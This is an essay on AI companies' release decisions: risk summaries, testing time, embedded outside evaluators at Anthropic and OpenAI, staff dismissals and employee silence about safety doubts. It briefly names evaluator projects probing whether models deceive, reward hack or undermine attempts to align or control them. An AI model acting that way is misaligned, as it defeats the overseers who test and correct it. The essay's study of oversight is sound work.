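A company can keep an accurate register of open issues and still release every model on schedule. BP's executives had seen a survey in which refinery workers said they feared a catastrophe, and OpenAI's had heard from testers that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. Neither group changed course. Perhaps executives usually know about the danger, go ahead because of money or competition, and point to a reassuring number afterwards. The number would then excuse the decision rather than cause it, and better briefs and registers would address the wrong problem.

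### The excuse argument, step by step

1. Executives who approve a risky release usually know that the risk is unresolved.
2. If they know this, the summary didn't make them think the question was settled.
3. Something else must explain the release, most likely competition, money or a deadline.
4. A better summary would leave that pressure as strong as before.
5. So a better summary wouldn't change the decision.

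The first premise is true in some cases. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also a doubling, though of the pace of AI progress. The public wording could mislead outsiders, but the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports, so they presumably knew how close the estimate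 was to two.

A ready-made verdict can also mislead people who are under no pressure to release a product and gain nothing from believing it. Most of the medical students who heard a wrong diagnosis missed the heart attack.

The second step also treats knowledge as all or nothing. An executive may know that testers were uneasy but wrongly believe that a good A/B test has resolved their doubts.

The weakest part is the move from the fourth step to the fifth, which assumes that a summary can affect a decision only by informing someone.

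### How a summary can lower the cost of going ahead

A green rating can make a release easier to defend even when it hides nothing from the CEO who approves it. Suppose a CEO has learned in conversation that a model's safeguards often fail in long chats. If the page for the board reads "Biological misuse: green", the CEO can sign it and, if something goes wrong, tell the directors, the press and a court that the model had passed the safety process. If the page instead reads "4 of 40 long attempts succeeded, cause unknown", the CEO learns nothing new but has to sign a page that records the failures.

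A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let D be the cost of delaying the release, p the chance of a serious failure, H the direct damage to the company and B the extra cost of blame. If a delay would remove the risk, an executive who weighs only these costs will release when

D > p × (H + B)

Say p is 10% and H is $200 million. With the green page, blame would cost $100 million, so the right-hand side is $30 million. With the explicit warning, blame would cost $400 million, so the right-hand side is $60 million. If a delay costs $50 million, the executive releases with the green page and waits with the warning. If a delay costs $200 million, the executive releases either way. The format therefore changes the decision only when a delay costs between $30 million and $60 million, and above $60 million the pressure to release determines it.

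These numbers are invented, but an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) found a similar effect on behaviour. Students chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 left a stranger with $1 instead of $5, only 26% took it. In another version, they couldn't see the stranger's payment unless they clicked to reveal it, which was free. Nearly half didn't click, and when taking $6 would leave the stranger with less, 63% took it. The groups were small, but later studies have mostly found the same pattern. An executive who doesn't open an appendix is a bit like a student who didn't click, although choosing between a few dollars in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to launch a product.

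An executive who knows that a question is open and releases anyway has accepted a risk, so "false closure" is the wrong name for that decision. The green page did a different kind of harm by making the risk easier to accept. It may still cause false closure among the directors if they know less than the CEO.

The reply also has the awkward consequence that people under pressure help choose the format. An executive who wants to be able to defend a release will prefer the green page and may ask for it.

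### What evidence would separate the explanations

If summaries mislead executives, if pressure decides, or if summaries lower the cost of going ahead, a company's records and experiments should look different.

| Evidence | Summaries mislead | Pressure decides | Summaries lower the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the decision | Directors treat the question as answered | Directors discuss the open question and proceed | Directors discuss it, then cite the rating as their defence |
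| A clearer page, same deadline | More delays | No change | More delays, if waiting is fairly cheap |
| The same clearer page, which outsiders will later read | No further change | No change | Still more delays |

The last row is the most useful. An executive learns the same thing from a warning whether or not anyone else will see it. If executives delay more often when they expect a court or a regulator to read the page, they are responding to the risk of blame as well as to the information. A company could test this by extending the experiment with two boards, giving some reviewers a tight deadline and telling some that their papers will become public.

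Dates in the records also matter, because results can't have persuaded executives who committed to a launch before the results existed. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week, and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI could have cancelled the party, so the invitation doesn't prove that it would have ignored bad results, but it suggests which result people expected.

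Delayed launches are evidence that the pressure to release doesn't always decide. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment scores. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier case, in which staff were trying out a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's training. Good test results hadn't stopped staff from noticing the problem. But suspending a limited internal trial is much less disruptive than missing a public launch, so we would expect a company to be cautious in this case.

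The most direct evidence would be a launch that changed because someone wrote a better summary, but there seems to be no public example. After a review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its February Risk Report, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, the main model in that report, three months before the review. The lack of examples is only weak evidence for the excuse argument, because companies rarely publish the drafts and minutes that would reveal one.

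### Less time to test

Pressure to release can also limit the evidence gathered before anyone writes a summary. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI denied compromising on safety, saying that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

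Both accounts may be largely true. Automated tests save time, and a company that frequently releases small updates may not need six months for each one. But automation speeds up the tests a company already has. If people need to work with a model for two months before they think of the right question, faster answers to the old questions won't replace that time.

Haste can also make the tests less independent. For example, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it and to help analyse the results. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", and said it expected development schedules to remain compressed. A one-page brief could mention that the model had helped to test itself, but this wouldn't restore the tests' independence.

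Safety rules can cause rushing too. Anthropic at first had to repeat its main tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and reported that the extra days had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That probably improved each round, but it also meant that a fast-improving model went longer between rounds.

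Time pressure is the best support for the argument that the format is only an excuse for release, because no format can show a result that nobody had time to obtain. But a brief can state that testers had five days, which makes the gap in testing visible and the release a little harder to defend.

### Outsiders who can keep a question open

If executives under pressure to release choose the tests, the format and the date, keeping a question open may require someone who isn't under that pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both created roles for such people.

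Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the oldest of these. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, public or private, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and who don't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But the board and the Trust receive the report only after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Reviewers get it within a week of the board and the Trust and are asked to comment within 30 days, so a critical review could appear a month after the decision it criticises. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

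The second arrangement puts outsiders inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like" access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic had a veto over METR's earlier reviews.

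OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them.

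| | May see | May publish | May block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports, internal criticism, regular briefings | Can request a public review by others | A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Its conclusions, with some redactions | No known power |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Results for released models only, with redactions | No known power |
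| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Reports, and the limits on its work | No known power |

None of the embedded assessors can stop a release. Transluce may have the best route to someone who can, because its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there directly. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay releases. Under the pilot's terms, the committee will also see results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public won't see.

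Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is a useful kind of open-issue list because it shows readers refusals they would otherwise not see.

For evaluators, being inside the company early may matter more than any formal power. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. Testing so late also means that outsiders raise questions when a delay would do the most damage. In the calculation above, D is much smaller three months before a launch than three days before.

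### Are the assessors independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR is small, and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside. The comparison with banks is weak because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't withdraw its supervisors' authority.

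Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR has since published at least one conclusion that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which was that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also reveal whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This is some evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, since METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

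Critics of OpenAI's programme object instead to the limited access it gives outside researchers. CEO Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but thinks the company may be retreating from Altman's pledge.

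Funding and timing could also weaken the assessors. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its announcement of a second group of evaluators, that nobody has settled how to fund this work or what evaluators should be allowed to see and report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but for other findings it could mean that the public learns about a problem only after the release.

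Even excellent assessors' work can be reduced to a summary such as "METR agrees that the risk is low", which is more persuasive than a company's own rating. An executive could use that sentence to defend a release that METR had serious reservations about. Anthropic insists that evaluators don't reduce its own accountability, but people who read only a headline may assume they do.

Giving assessors a veto would solve one problem, but assessors could be wrong, nobody elected them, and the pressure now on executives would move to them. A company could instead let assessors add questions to the open-issue register that only they can close. The CEO could still release the model with a question open, but would first have to send the board a written reason. This wouldn't stop a determined CEO, but it would increase the blame they could expect if the release went badly, which is the part of the calculation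 that a format can change.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

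Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and a safety concern doesn't give employees unlimited permission to share them. But the dismissals' effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may share can protect themselves by telling assessors less. OpenAI's embedded assessments, with METR among the assessors, began about five weeks later. The company's protocols for them cover discussions with employees, and how clearly staff understand those rules may affect what the assessors learn.

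### Why people keep doubts to themselves

Research on other workplaces suggests that employees often stay silent even when no one has been fired. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 34 recalled keeping an important concern from a boss. They usually did so because they feared looking like troublemakers or damaging a relationship, or because they believed nothing would change. Amy Edmondson, who studies this subject at Harvard Business School, listed similar barriers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), and added steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent.

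A lack of reported concerns is hard to interpret, as one of Edmondson's early findings shows. In a 1996 study of hospital units, she expected the better-led nursing teams to make fewer drug errors, but they had more errors on record, probably because their nurses felt safer reporting mistakes. Similarly, a safety team that raises no doubts before a launch may have none, or may have learned not to mention them. At the same workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents.

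Anthropic's formal channel addresses several of these fears. Staff can report possible breaches of the company's safety policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board receives a summary of the reports every quarter. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

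But this channel is for broken rules, and many important doubts aren't about rules. The OpenAI testers who thought GPT-4o felt off had no violation to report. Such doubts usually come up in ordinary meetings, where leaders should follow Edmondson's advice to ask questions, show that they appreciate bad news as well as good, and make risk a routine subject. An anonymous form wouldn't have done much to help the data scientists described by Melissa Valentine of Stanford, who gave up practices they thought important because they had less authority than others on their team.

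Small signals from the company can also affect what staff report. In Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6, only worrying answers led to a discussion with the people running the survey. Even if every discussion was friendly, a busy employee might give a reassuring answer next time to avoid one. Contacting a few of the people who gave reassuring answers would have removed this difference.

The belief that speaking up changes nothing may be the hardest barrier to remove, because it is sometimes correct. Staff have reason to think speaking up is worth the trouble if the company tells each person who raised a doubt what it did in response, and can name a launch it delayed because of such a doubt. If it can't name such a launch after many launches, better protection from retaliation probably won't persuade them.
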